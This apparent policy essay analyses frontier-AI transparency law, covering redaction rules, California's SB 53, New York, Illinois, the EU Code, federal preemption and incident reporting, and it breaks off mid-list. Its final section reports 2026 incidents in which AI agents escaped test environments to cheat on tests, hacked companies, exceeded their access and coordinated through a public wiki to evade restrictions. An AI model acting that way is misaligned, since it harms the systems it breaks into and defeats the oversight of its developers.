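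National security is a valid ground for withholding facts about how weapons work or what the government knows about an enemy. An official with the authority to classify information should make that decision and sign it. A developer has no such authority and may like being seen as vital to the nation. This justification is easy to abuse because whoever invokes it can say that the explanation is secret too.

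Privacy can justify withholding the identities of users whose conversations appear in incident logs, and of junior staff who might receive threats. Removing their names and other identifying details is usually enough. A company misuses privacy as a justification if it withholds a whole log because one customer appears in it, or hides which executive approved a release, since approving releases is part of that executive's job.

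### Lessons from software and aviation

Software researchers routinely delay publishing information that is dangerous now but won't be for long. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and sets a deadline, which is normally 90 days at Google's Project Zero. The researcher publishes once the maker has fixed the flaw or the deadline has passed. Secrecy protects users in the meantime, and the deadline keeps the maker from putting off the fix.

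This works well for jailbreaks, because a developer can change the safeguards on a model that it hosts, and publication then helps other developers check for the same weakness. It works badly for weights that people have already downloaded, and worse for biology, where no defense against a pathogen can be developed and distributed within 90 days. A developer that withholds something should therefore say whether the danger will pass and, if so, set a date to reconsider.

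Aviation safety agencies publish accounts of what went wrong without identifying the people involved. Since 1976, pilots, controllers and mechanics in the United States have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, which has no power over their licences. NASA removes identifying details and puts the reports in a public database. The Federal Aviation Administration, which does have that power, agrees not to use the reports for enforcement, except in cases of accidents or crimes. After a crash, federal investigators publish their findings and can release a transcript of the relevant cockpit conversation, which gives engineers what they need. The law forbids them to release the recording, which spares families from hearing the voices.

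Frontier AI has too few companies to copy all of this. Thousands of pilots could have made a given mistake, but if an anonymous report described an agent escaping from a well-known coding product, readers would know which company was involved. Removing names can still protect an engineer inside a large company, but it won't do much for the company, which needs the protection less.

### The redaction rules

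Section 22757.12(f) of California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lets a developer redact the documents it must publish where this is "necessary to protect" its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. The developer must describe "the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version and keep the unredacted information for five years.

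The closed list of grounds improves on what developers had written for themselves. OpenAI's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), allows it to redact or summarise results "where necessary, such as to protect intellectual property or safety". The words "such as" leave room for other reasons. Having to justify a redaction should also discourage careless ones. A useful justification might be that the developer removed two sentences naming the laboratory step where the model helped most, and that the conclusion doesn't depend on them. A phrase like "removed for security reasons" would be too vague to help the reader.

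The rule has a large gap, though, because California requires only summaries of a model's risk assessments and their results. A developer has to justify blacking out a paragraph but not leaving it out of the summary entirely, so a cautious lawyer will prefer to leave it out. The law's separate ban on misleading statements limits this somewhat, but a summary can be uninformative without being misleading. Developers can also keep their explanations for redactions short, because they have to explain them only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction".

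The rule also doesn't give anyone outside the company a routine right to read the full text. The five-year copy is useful mainly if someone later has the legal power to demand it, for example in a lawsuit. Nothing requires the developer to publish the text once the danger has passed.

New York nearly did better. The original bill, the New York State Legislature's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, allowed redactions on similar grounds and also to protect employee and customer privacy. In December 2025, Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* described a version that required developers to give the attorney general and the state's homeland security division access to unredacted safety protocols. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that legislators then replaced the text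 to bring it into line with California's. The redaction clause in the replacement, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has almost the same wording as California's. Officials lost their express right to the full text, and developers can now redact information for privacy only where another law requires it or one of the listed grounds covers it.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same clause but also requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor from 2028. The auditor can see the unredacted version of everything the developer publishes under the act, though the developer may insist that the auditor read it on the premises and take no notes. State officials are entitled only to a redacted copy of the auditor's report, so the auditor, whom the developer pays, can see more than the attorney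 general. The act also exempts unredacted audit reports in officials' possession from public-records requests, which suggests that its drafters expected officials to obtain some.

The EU Code takes nearly the opposite approach to California's. Developers that sign it must give the AI Office unredacted access to their frameworks within five business days of confirming them, and detailed evaluation results on request. EU law requires the office to protect confidential information. Signatories have to publish only a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, the large-scale dangers that the AI Act covers. They can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards, and the Code doesn't require them to mark or explain what they removed.

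| | Grounds for removal | Must the developer explain? | Who gets the full text | How long the developer keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Trade secrets, developer's cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | Yes, as far as the reason for secrecy allows | Nobody by default | 5 years |
| New York | Same as California | Same as California | Nobody by default | 5 years |
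| Illinois | Same as California | Same as California | Independent auditor, from 2028 | 5 years; audit report for as long as the model is deployed plus 5 years |
| EU Code | Effectiveness of safeguards, sensitive commercial information | No | AI Office gets the framework automatically and evaluation details on request | At least 10 years after release for evaluation details |

A legislature could combine the European rule, which is better for regulators, with the Californian rule, which is better for readers. It should also set a date for reviewing each redaction.

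It could also make more use of confidential filings. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes publishing redacted versions of the internal-use risk summaries that large developers must file with California and New York. This would take little work because the text already exists. The paper also argues that developers have only weak incentives to mislead in such reports, since a written record could later be used as evidence against them. That argument is more persuasive if outsiders can read some of the record.

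Someone other than the party making the redactions should say whether the missing text matters. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that evaluators explain whether redactions affect their conclusions, and points to two reports from this year. METR and Redwood Research described the significance of the redactions in their investigation of OpenAI. METR's broader *Frontier Risk Report* acknowledges leaving out some supporting context but doesn't mark each omission, so readers can't tell exactly where the public evidence is less complete than the private evidence.

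### Sorting a biological-risk evaluation

Anthropic's May 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) point out in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that a reader couldn't tell whether the questions tested factual knowledge or reasoning and planning. Suppose a developer runs a similar test today and has to decide which of the threshold, score, method and answers to publish.

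The threshold should be public, preferably before the test begins. An attacker learns no biology from knowing that a developer would become worried at 80%. Readers need the number to judge the result and to notice if the developer later changes it, as Mowshowitz noticed with CB-2.

The overall score should be public too, with the number of questions, the margin of error and the score that human experts get. An attacker might use published scores to choose a model, but he could also try a few himself. A breakdown by stage of weapon-making is more dangerous to publish because it shows where the model helps most. The developer should put it in a confidential filing, since a government with classified knowledge can judge which stages matter. California has no such filing for tests of a publicly released model, so a developer there would have to volunteer the breakdown. The EU AI Office could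 request it from a developer that has signed the Code.

Most of the method can be public, including the question format, the grading, the exact version of the model and whether its safeguards were on. These details can change what a score means. In OpenAI's report on its o3 model, o3 and its predecessor, o1, both scored 59% on a virology test that required picking a single correct answer. When the test's makers later ran a harder version that required finding every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format had hidden the improvement. OpenAI had disclosed the format, and the makers recommended the harder version only after the o3 report came out, so the example supports publishing methods but is not evidence of deceit.

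The exact prompts and training methods that got dangerous answers out of the model should go only to an outside evaluator. They could serve as instructions for misuse, but without them nobody can judge whether the developer tested the model thoroughly enough.

The developer can publish one question and a sample response, with the dangerous specifics blacked out. Reed and colleagues note that OpenAI has done this before. One example shows how hard the test is, and the test stays nearly as useful even though future models might train on that example. The evaluator should see the remaining questions and nearly all the answers to check the grading.

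The developer should withhold any model answer that improves on the published science of making a weapon. Each copy is another chance for a leak, and the evaluator can check the grading without seeing the answer. But the developer should tell the government that the answer exists, because a model that can produce one is dangerous whatever its average score.

McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers give sensitive details to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and publish its statement in the model's report. The statement is useful only if it specifies what the third party read and whether it agrees with the developer, since "External experts reviewed our results" could be true even if the experts strongly disagreed with them.

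### How much developers publish

Reed and colleagues compared three of the most detailed reports from spring 2025, on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the STREAM standard that McCaslin and colleagues had proposed. Of the 23 criteria they summarised, 16 were at least partly met by at least one report, and seven were met by none. No report included a sample question, full details of how the developer had drawn out the model's abilities, or a description of what results would have proved its conclusion wrong. For its best-documented test, the Gemini report at least partly met 5 of 19 applicable criteria, and the Opus 4 report met 11 of 23.

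These grades come from people who helped write the standard, although two of them usually scored each test separately and they invited the companies to object. The models are also old by now, and later reports may be better. The finding that developers left out a lot of information that was safe to publish seems more likely to last. Google, for example, compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other published work, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest. One comparison favored Gemini because the experts had taken a harder version of the test. Still, the experts' scores were already public, so Google could have safely included them in its report.

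Developers also say little about changes to their safety frameworks, where secrecy is even harder to justify because the old and new versions are usually both public. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments through successive versions and compared the changes with each developer's own account of them. The accounts failed to properly identify 64% of material changes. This figure was 70% for changes that weakened a commitment and 52% for those that strengthened one. Even counting vague mentions, the accounts missed 30% of material changes. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because a Claude model helped with the first round of coding and no second person coded the changes independently.

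Zhu also found that the changelog for Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework describes four versions, but that the portal hosting the document no longer has the three earlier texts. Readers therefore can't check Anthropic's account of what it changed. None of the usual grounds for secrecy seems to apply to text that was already available, since anyone who wanted to misuse it could have saved a copy.

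## Writing a disclosure duty for developers

California's SB 53 formally bans the kind of silent revision that Zhu found. A large developer that makes a material change to its safety framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. But the law doesn't require the developer to keep the old version online, so a reader who didn't save a copy may have nothing to compare the new one with. Details like this determine whether a disclosure law works, and SB 53 is the best text in which to study them because New York and Illinois both borrowed heavily from it.

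### Which companies to cover

California's SB 53 uses the two thresholds common to the state laws, one for computing power and one for revenue. The law applies as soon as training begins. Later fine-tuning counts towards the computing total, and affiliates' sales count towards the revenue total. Most of the duties fall only on "large" developers, those above the revenue threshold.

The computing power used to train a model is a crude measure of its danger, but a company can estimate it before training starts. A test based on what a model can do would identify dangerous models more accurately, but nobody would know whether the law applied until the company had run the evaluations that the law is supposed to make public. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the expert group that Governor Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047 thought that computing power worked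 best as an easy-to-apply first filter.

The second filter is revenue, which exempts start-ups but also any laboratory that has raised billions from investors, sells nothing yet and uses its model in-house. New York first chose to measure spending instead. According to Mondaq, the RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models. It also counted some cheaper models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one. Legislators then replaced the spending test with California's revenue test, which was simpler for companies but exempted the laboratory with no customers.

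The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, combines the two. It would define a large developer as one that, over 36 months, took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Because a company must meet both conditions, a laboratory with no revenue would again be exempt. The bill would also let officials raise the thresholds but not lower them, which is a strange choice when better methods keep reducing the computing power that a given capability requires. California's Department of Technology must recommend updated definitions every year from 2027, and these can be broader or narrower, but only the legislature can adopt them.

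### What to publish, and when

A large developer's framework must describe how it approaches ten topics:

1. using national, international and industry standards;
2. setting the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and testing for them;
3. applying safeguards based on the test results;
4. reviewing the tests and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house;
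5. using outside parties to assess risks and safeguards;
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a changed model needs a new report;
7. protecting unreleased model weights from theft or tampering;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. making sure that its own staff follow these processes;
10. managing the risks of in-house use, including a model that gets around oversight.

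The developer must review the framework at least once a year. It must also publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. Every frontier developer must include basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, which are nearly useless for judging safety. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and other steps they took under the framework. A system card that contains all this information meets the reporting requirement.

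The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have required a developer to disclose how long outside testers had the model before release, how much access they got, and whether the developer had limited what they could tell the public or the government. If releasing the model posed a catastrophic risk, the developer would also have had to explain why it was going ahead. Under the final text, one sentence naming the testers might be enough to comply. A legislature that copies SB 53 should restore these requirements, since the answers reveal no biological information and the company already knows them.

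A practical advantage of tying the report to deployment is that a release is a public event with an indisputable date. But a company can publish the report at the same time as it releases the model, which is too late for anyone to object beforehand, and it never has to publish a report on a model it doesn't release.

Under a separate provision of SB 53 on in-house use, large developers send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use, every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies. These summaries are confidential and exempt from California's public-records law. The July version of the bill would have required developers to publish the assessments on their websites. The justification given in the committee's analysis was that the most serious risks may emerge well before deployment. The legislature's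 stated reason for secrecy is that the information might threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. That is a good reason to redact some passages, which the July version already allowed, but not to withhold everything.

The FRONTIER Act would keep the quarterly summaries and add an exception to the public reporting requirement. A developer that released a model under confidentiality obligations for security reasons could send the report to the Commerce Department and postpone publishing it until a wider release. This makes some sense for a model that only a few security teams can use. But the delay would also cover the period when outsiders most want to know what the company has built, so a time limit would help.

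### Who sets the standard

SB 53 lets each company write its own framework and then holds the company to it. A large developer that breaks its own rules can face the same fine as one that publishes nothing. This rewards vagueness, because a promise to "consider appropriate measures" is much harder to break than a promise to stop training when a model passes a stated threshold.

There is still a decent case for starting this way, because nobody knows yet which tests will matter in three years, and a legislature that wrote today's tests into a statute would probably be stuck with them. But the law falls short of the "standardized, and objective" reporting the legislature called for in the preamble, because two companies can cover all ten topics with tests that no reader could compare.

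The FRONTIER Act would go further. It would give a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks. Licensed private verifiers would also judge whether the largest developers' safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. This test looks less useful than the minimum requirements, because a company that sincerely expects to cure cancer could use it to justify quite a large chance of disaster, and most of the people bearing the risk would have no say.

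The EU chose a shared standard, the Code of Practice. Meta refused to sign it, but a company that doesn't sign must still show the Commission that it complies with the AI Act.

A state that isn't ready to write minimum requirements could take the smaller step of requiring companies to define each threshold as an observable result and to say what they will do when they get that result. Companies would still choose the thresholds, but readers could tell when a model had crossed one.

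### Punishing false statements

A developer could complete every required document and then mislead people in interviews. SB 53 therefore bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. The ban applies everywhere, including in system cards, blog posts and podcasts. Large developers also may not misstate how well they follow their frameworks.

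The ban doesn't apply to a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was also reasonable under the circumstances. For example, Anthropic's claim that its model falls short of CB-2 would not violate the ban if staff believed it and had sensible tests to support it, even if a later study proved it wrong. The exemption would not cover the claim if executives believed it but had dismissed a test that suggested otherwise.

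Without the exception, a careful lawyer would tell the company to publish the bare minimum, since any estimate that turned out wrong could lead to a lawsuit. The exception does make the duty harder to enforce, because the Attorney General has to argue about what was reasonable in a field with few settled methods, against a company that can afford plenty of expert witnesses. On balance it still seems worth having, because the public needs developers to publish uncertain judgements.

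The clause also covers only catastrophic risks. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The harm must also arise in one of three ways: a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. The clause therefore doesn't cover a company's false claim that its chatbot is safe for teenagers, and the Attorney General would have to use a different law to act on one.

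The federal bill is much weaker here. Its ban covers only false statements in the transparency report, so it wouldn't apply to what an executive says on stage. Even in the report, it covers only false statements that the developer makes "knowingly". The bill keeps the good-faith exception, but this adds little, since people rarely say in good faith something they know to be false.

### Enforcement and fines

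Only California's Attorney General can sue to enforce these duties. This keeps rivals and opportunists from suing over every poorly worded disclosure. But if the Attorney General is short of experts, busy, or reluctant to upset a large local employer, nobody else can sue.

Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general could opt in and enforce the federal rules alongside the US Attorney General. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) defended joint enforcement in an earlier draft by arguing that the federal government shouldn't be "a single point of failure". The bill's text undercuts this argument somewhat, because once the US Attorney General sues a company, no state can start a case over the same violations, and a state that has already sued must wait. An administration friendly to the company could therefore hold up a strong state case by filing a weak federal one.

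SB 53 fines only large developers, up to $1 million depending on the severity of the violation. A smaller frontier developer must still publish its basic report and tell the truth, but it faces no fine under this law if it doesn't.

For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.002% of revenue, or about ten and a half minutes of sales. New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for later violations, which is 0.006% of revenue. The EU maximum of 3% of worldwide turnover would be $1.5 billion, or about eleven days of sales.

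The fine needed to deter a company depends on its chance of getting caught. If hiding a bad result is worth $10 million to a developer and it has a one-in-four chance of being caught, the fine has to exceed $40 million to deter it. The state laws' maximum fines for a first violation are far below that. The RAISE Act, as Hochul signed it, allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but the amendments cut these to $1 million and $3 million.

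Fining developers for each day of a violation raises the maximum penalty more than a small increase in the cap would. The FRONTIER Act also sets a maximum of $1 million per violation, but it counts each day as a new violation, so a document missing for a year could lead to $365 million in fines, or 0.73% of the hypothetical developer's revenue. A legislature that chose daily fines could set a low rate for late paperwork and a high one for deception.

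### New York, Illinois and the EU

New York's duties begin on 1 January 2027, and large developers must also register with the state by that date, according to The Paypers. In Illinois, Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor start only on 1 January 2028, according to the National Law Review (2026). The article gives no separate start date for the transparency reports, so they appear to begin when the act takes effect. For one year, then, large developers will have to summarise for Illinois the assessments they made under a framework that the state doesn't yet require. In practice, they will use the framework they already publish for California.

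| | New York: RAISE Act as amended | Illinois: SB 315 | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Same | Developers of models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations |
| Start | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 for registration and, it appears, transparency reports; 1 January 2028 for frameworks and audits | 2 August 2025 for new models; 2 August 2026 for the Commission's power to fine |
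| What the public gets | Framework and transparency reports | Transparency reports; from 2028, framework and redacted audit report | Summary of training data; summaries of safety documents only where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| What officials get | Incident reports, summaries of risk from internal use, registration details | Incident reports, registration details, redacted audit report | Full framework, a safety report on each model, and more on request |
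| Who writes the standard | The developer | The developer | EU legislators, with details in the Code |
| False statements | Banned | Banned, with a good-faith exception | Fines for giving the Commission incorrect or misleading information on request |
| Who enforces | Attorney General, with DIGIT as overseer | Attorney General | European Commission |
| Maximum fine | $1 million, then $3 million | Same | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

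The EU requires every developer of a general-purpose model on its market to publish a summary of the model's training data. SB 53 has no such requirement, but California imposes a similar duty through a separate law, which one American company is challenging in court.

### What the industry objects to

The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed SB 53 while it was in the Assembly. The California Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of technology trade groups opposed it unless legislators amended it. Since then, trade associations have mostly complained about having too many different laws.

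Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) gives the figures behind this complaint. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that he expects from faster AI adoption, and the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions. It also covers every kind of state AI law together, so it is almost no help in judging the cost of publishing a safety framework.

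At a December debate, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, argued that inconsistent rules burden smaller businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His example was online safety laws that require age verification but restrict the personal data needed for it. That complaint is fair for those laws, but it is a weak objection to the frontier laws, which are worded very similarly and place their main duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Where they differ, as with deadlines for reporting incidents, a company can usually comply with all of them by following the strictest.

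In August 2025, seven weeks before Newsom signed SB 53, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer sent him a letter titled *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025). Lehane recommended that California treat developers as compliant with state law once they signed the EU Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. He argued that this would avoid duplication, that federal testers have classified knowledge no state can match, and that Chinese companies would ignore state law and benefit from the burden on their American rivals.

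He is right about classified knowledge. But the proposal would have removed most of what the public gets from SB 53. Under the Code, companies send information mainly to the AI Office, the federal agreements are voluntary, and the federal testing centre has since stopped publishing its research. The proposal in the letter would also have given companies credit for signing an agreement, whatever they did afterwards.

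California adopted a narrower version of the idea that covers only incident reports. The state can accept compliance with a federal rule if that rule is at least roughly as strict. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but a company that chooses this route and then breaks the federal rule also violates California's law.

In September 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported. It had previously asked for credit for voluntary agreements. The company still seems to prefer one national set of rules to several state ones.

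### The limit on compelled speech

American courts often treat an order to speak as seriously as a ban on speaking, so a company can challenge a disclosure law under the First Amendment. The main exception comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Ohio had disciplined a lawyer whose advertisement promised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that a state may require a business to include "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unduly burdensome. Later courts have extended this rule to some health and safety warnings.

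If a state can't use the exception, its law may have to pass strict scrutiny, which few laws do. The state would have to prove that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

*X Corp. v. Bonta* should worry drafters. A 2022 California law made large social media companies report twice a year on whether and how they defined hate speech, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference, and what they did about each. A district judge thought the law fitted within *Zauderer*. In September 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, disagreed, holding that the reports went well beyond the terms of a commercial transaction and made the company express opinions on some of the most contested subjects in politics. It applied strict scrutiny and found that X would probably win. California settled in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce those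 parts of the law.

A catastrophic-risk report falls between a warning label and X's reports. Like a label, it concerns physical dangers from the company's own product. But people disagree fiercely about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, and a company that finds the worry silly must still write about it. California could argue that SB 53 lets the company reach any conclusion it reasonably believes, but X was also free to report that it had no definition of hate speech, which weakens that argument.

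The clauses safest from legal challenge require a company to report what it did: which tests it ran, on which version of the model, with what scores, and who checked them. A clause that requires the company's opinion of the risk to society is much easier to challenge. SB 53 requires both, but it provides that if a court strikes down one clause, the others remain in force.

The ban on false statements is probably easier to defend under the First Amendment. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals and refused to treat every lie as unprotected speech. But SB 53's ban is much closer to ordinary fraud law, since it covers a company's material claims about its own products and excuses honest, reasonable mistakes.

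Elon Musk's xAI is challenging a related California law, AB 2013, which since January 2026 has required developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data. The company sued at the end of December 2025, arguing that the law compels speech, is too vague to follow, and takes its trade secrets without compensation. In March 2026 a federal judge in California refused to block the law while the case continued, finding that xAI hadn't shown it was likely to succeed. The ruling is encouraging for drafters, but it is preliminary, and a list of datasets is more clearly factual than a judgement about catastrophe. xAI and the Justice Department also sued over Colorado's broader AI law, but the state replaced it before any court ruled.

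### Federal bills and preemption

Lawsuits challenge state laws one at a time, but Congress can override all of those laws together through preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same subject. Congress has so far declined to do this, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

President Trump then sought a similar result without Congress. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and he made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that a federal regulatory scheme preempts laws like Colorado's where they conflict with it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law, according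 to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so these moves depend on persuading courts that some existing federal law already preempts the state laws.

Trahan, a Democrat, and Obernolte, a Republican, released a draft called the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. It would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. DLA Piper warned in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that this freeze could override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. Trahan's office said the draft would override California's training-data law, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Within two weeks, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states had signed a letter against the freeze, as Broadband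 Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports. The lawmakers predicted that technology companies would use the freeze in court to challenge many kinds of state laws.

The FRONTIER Act, which the two sponsors introduced on 23 July, narrowed the subjects but dropped the time limit. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. They could still regulate the companies and people who use AI, protect minors and apply their general laws. It is unclear whether existing state laws would survive, because the clause refers only to "new" obligations, but the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of what it is aimed at. If Congress means to repeal these laws, it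 should say so in the text. Otherwise companies and states will spend years in court over the meaning of "new".

Timing is a bigger problem. Brad Carson, the president of the advocacy group ARI, objected that the bill would override state laws immediately, while the market for private verifiers would take years to build. The bill's deadlines support his objection. Developers would have a year after enactment to publish a federal framework, and the government would have 180 days to set up a way to receive incident reports. California's versions of both duties could cease to apply in the meantime. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far, suggested in a statement on Capitol Releases that state laws be left alone until their federal replacements are ready.

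In October, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing lawmakers its own draft AI safety bill. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays the report, the draft would require developers to test frontier models, be open about the findings and get independent evaluations. It would also override certain state laws, including California's. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge, and could do so only in the face of an imminent catastrophe. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue the order, and it would be up to the company to challenge it. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic had written in June that states should keep their full authority unless there is a strong federal law, so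 its position is consistent only if its draft would be such a law.

The November elections gave Democrats both houses of Congress and changed the bargaining. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only weaker state laws, and that Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes. Trahan released a summary of this approach, which she calls "floor preemption", on 19 November, but she hadn't published the full text by the end of the month.

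A floor would protect the better parts of state law, such as California's ban on false statements, which is wider than the federal bill's. But someone would have to decide which laws are more protective, and that isn't always obvious. California's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents, for example, is looser than the bill's 72 hours. A court comparing the laws as a whole would have to weigh the wider ban against the looser deadline. If it compared them clause by clause, it could keep California's ban and discard its deadline, which seems closer to what Trahan intends. She could prevent a dispute over the method by writing clause-by-clause comparison into the bill.

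Schruers still wants one national standard. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, thinks Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them. Doug Fiefia is a Republican state representative in Utah whose own frontier bill died after the White House opposed it. He accepts a federal role in catastrophic risks that cross state lines but dislikes even a temporary freeze, saying at the December debate that "three years is a lifetime in AI." The FRONTIER Act as introduced will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, within days of the New York and Illinois laws taking effect.

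## Reporting safety incidents in time

On 16 July 2026 the model-hosting company Hugging Face disclosed that someone had attacked its systems. Four days later OpenAI found that the attackers were probably its own AI agents. Incident reports are supposed to cover such events. A transparency report could not have covered this one, because a developer publishes that kind of report when it releases a model, and these agents were in the middle of a test.

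Anyone who writes an incident-reporting rule has to decide which events count, when the reporting period starts, whom the developer must tell and how much the public will learn. The three state laws share a definition of an incident and differ mainly on timing, while the EU has its own list of harms.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU (AI Act and Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | Same | Same | "Serious incidents", including serious cybersecurity breaches |
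| What starts the clock | The developer discovers the incident | The developer determines that an incident occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe it | The developer learns enough to reasonably believe it | The developer becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | Same | Same | No separate deadline |
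| Who gets the report | Office of Emergency Services | The state's new AI office, DIGIT | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

Of the state laws, only California's was in force in July. New York's governor had signed the final amendments to the RAISE Act on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, but the act had not yet taken effect. The EU's reporting duty also applied, but the Commission couldn't yet fine anyone for breaching it.

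### The incidents of 2026

Two OpenAI models escaped a secure test environment and attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the models were apparently looking for information that would let them cheat on the test. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had hacked into three companies during cybersecurity tests. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests were misconfigured and dated back to April.

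Another case came to light in September. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) reports that agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used a German wiki for software developers to store results, share answers with each other and leave tips for later agents. Four security researchers counted 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages by 3,103 agents. Some of the agents also tried to get round their own restrictions and to exploit flaws in the site.

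In Australia, an AI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. The government heard about it on 10 September. Google confirmed an incident the same month, after the press had reported it.

The delays in this table run from the first day of each incident.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found out | When the victim or a government knew | When the public knew |
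|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July (9 days) | Hugging Face, by 16 July (5 days) | The attack, 16 July (5 days); full reports, 26 August (46 days) |
| The German wiki | 11 May–2 July | Unclear | European Commission, by 7 September (at most 119 days) | By 7 September (at most 119 days) |
| Anthropic and three companies | From April | Unclear | European Commission, before the public | 30 July (91 to 120 days) |
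| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | Unclear | Australian government, 10 September (84 days) | By 6 October (at most 110 days) |
| Google | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | September, after press reports |

The quickest disclosure came from a victim, Hugging Face, rather than from a developer. The gaps in the third column are the biggest problem, because the legal deadlines all depend on what the developer knew and when. The bare confirmation in Google's row is of little use, because nobody can calculate a delay from it.

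### What counts as an incident

Under the law that the California Legislature passed, a critical safety incident is any of these:

1. someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
2. a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
3. a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
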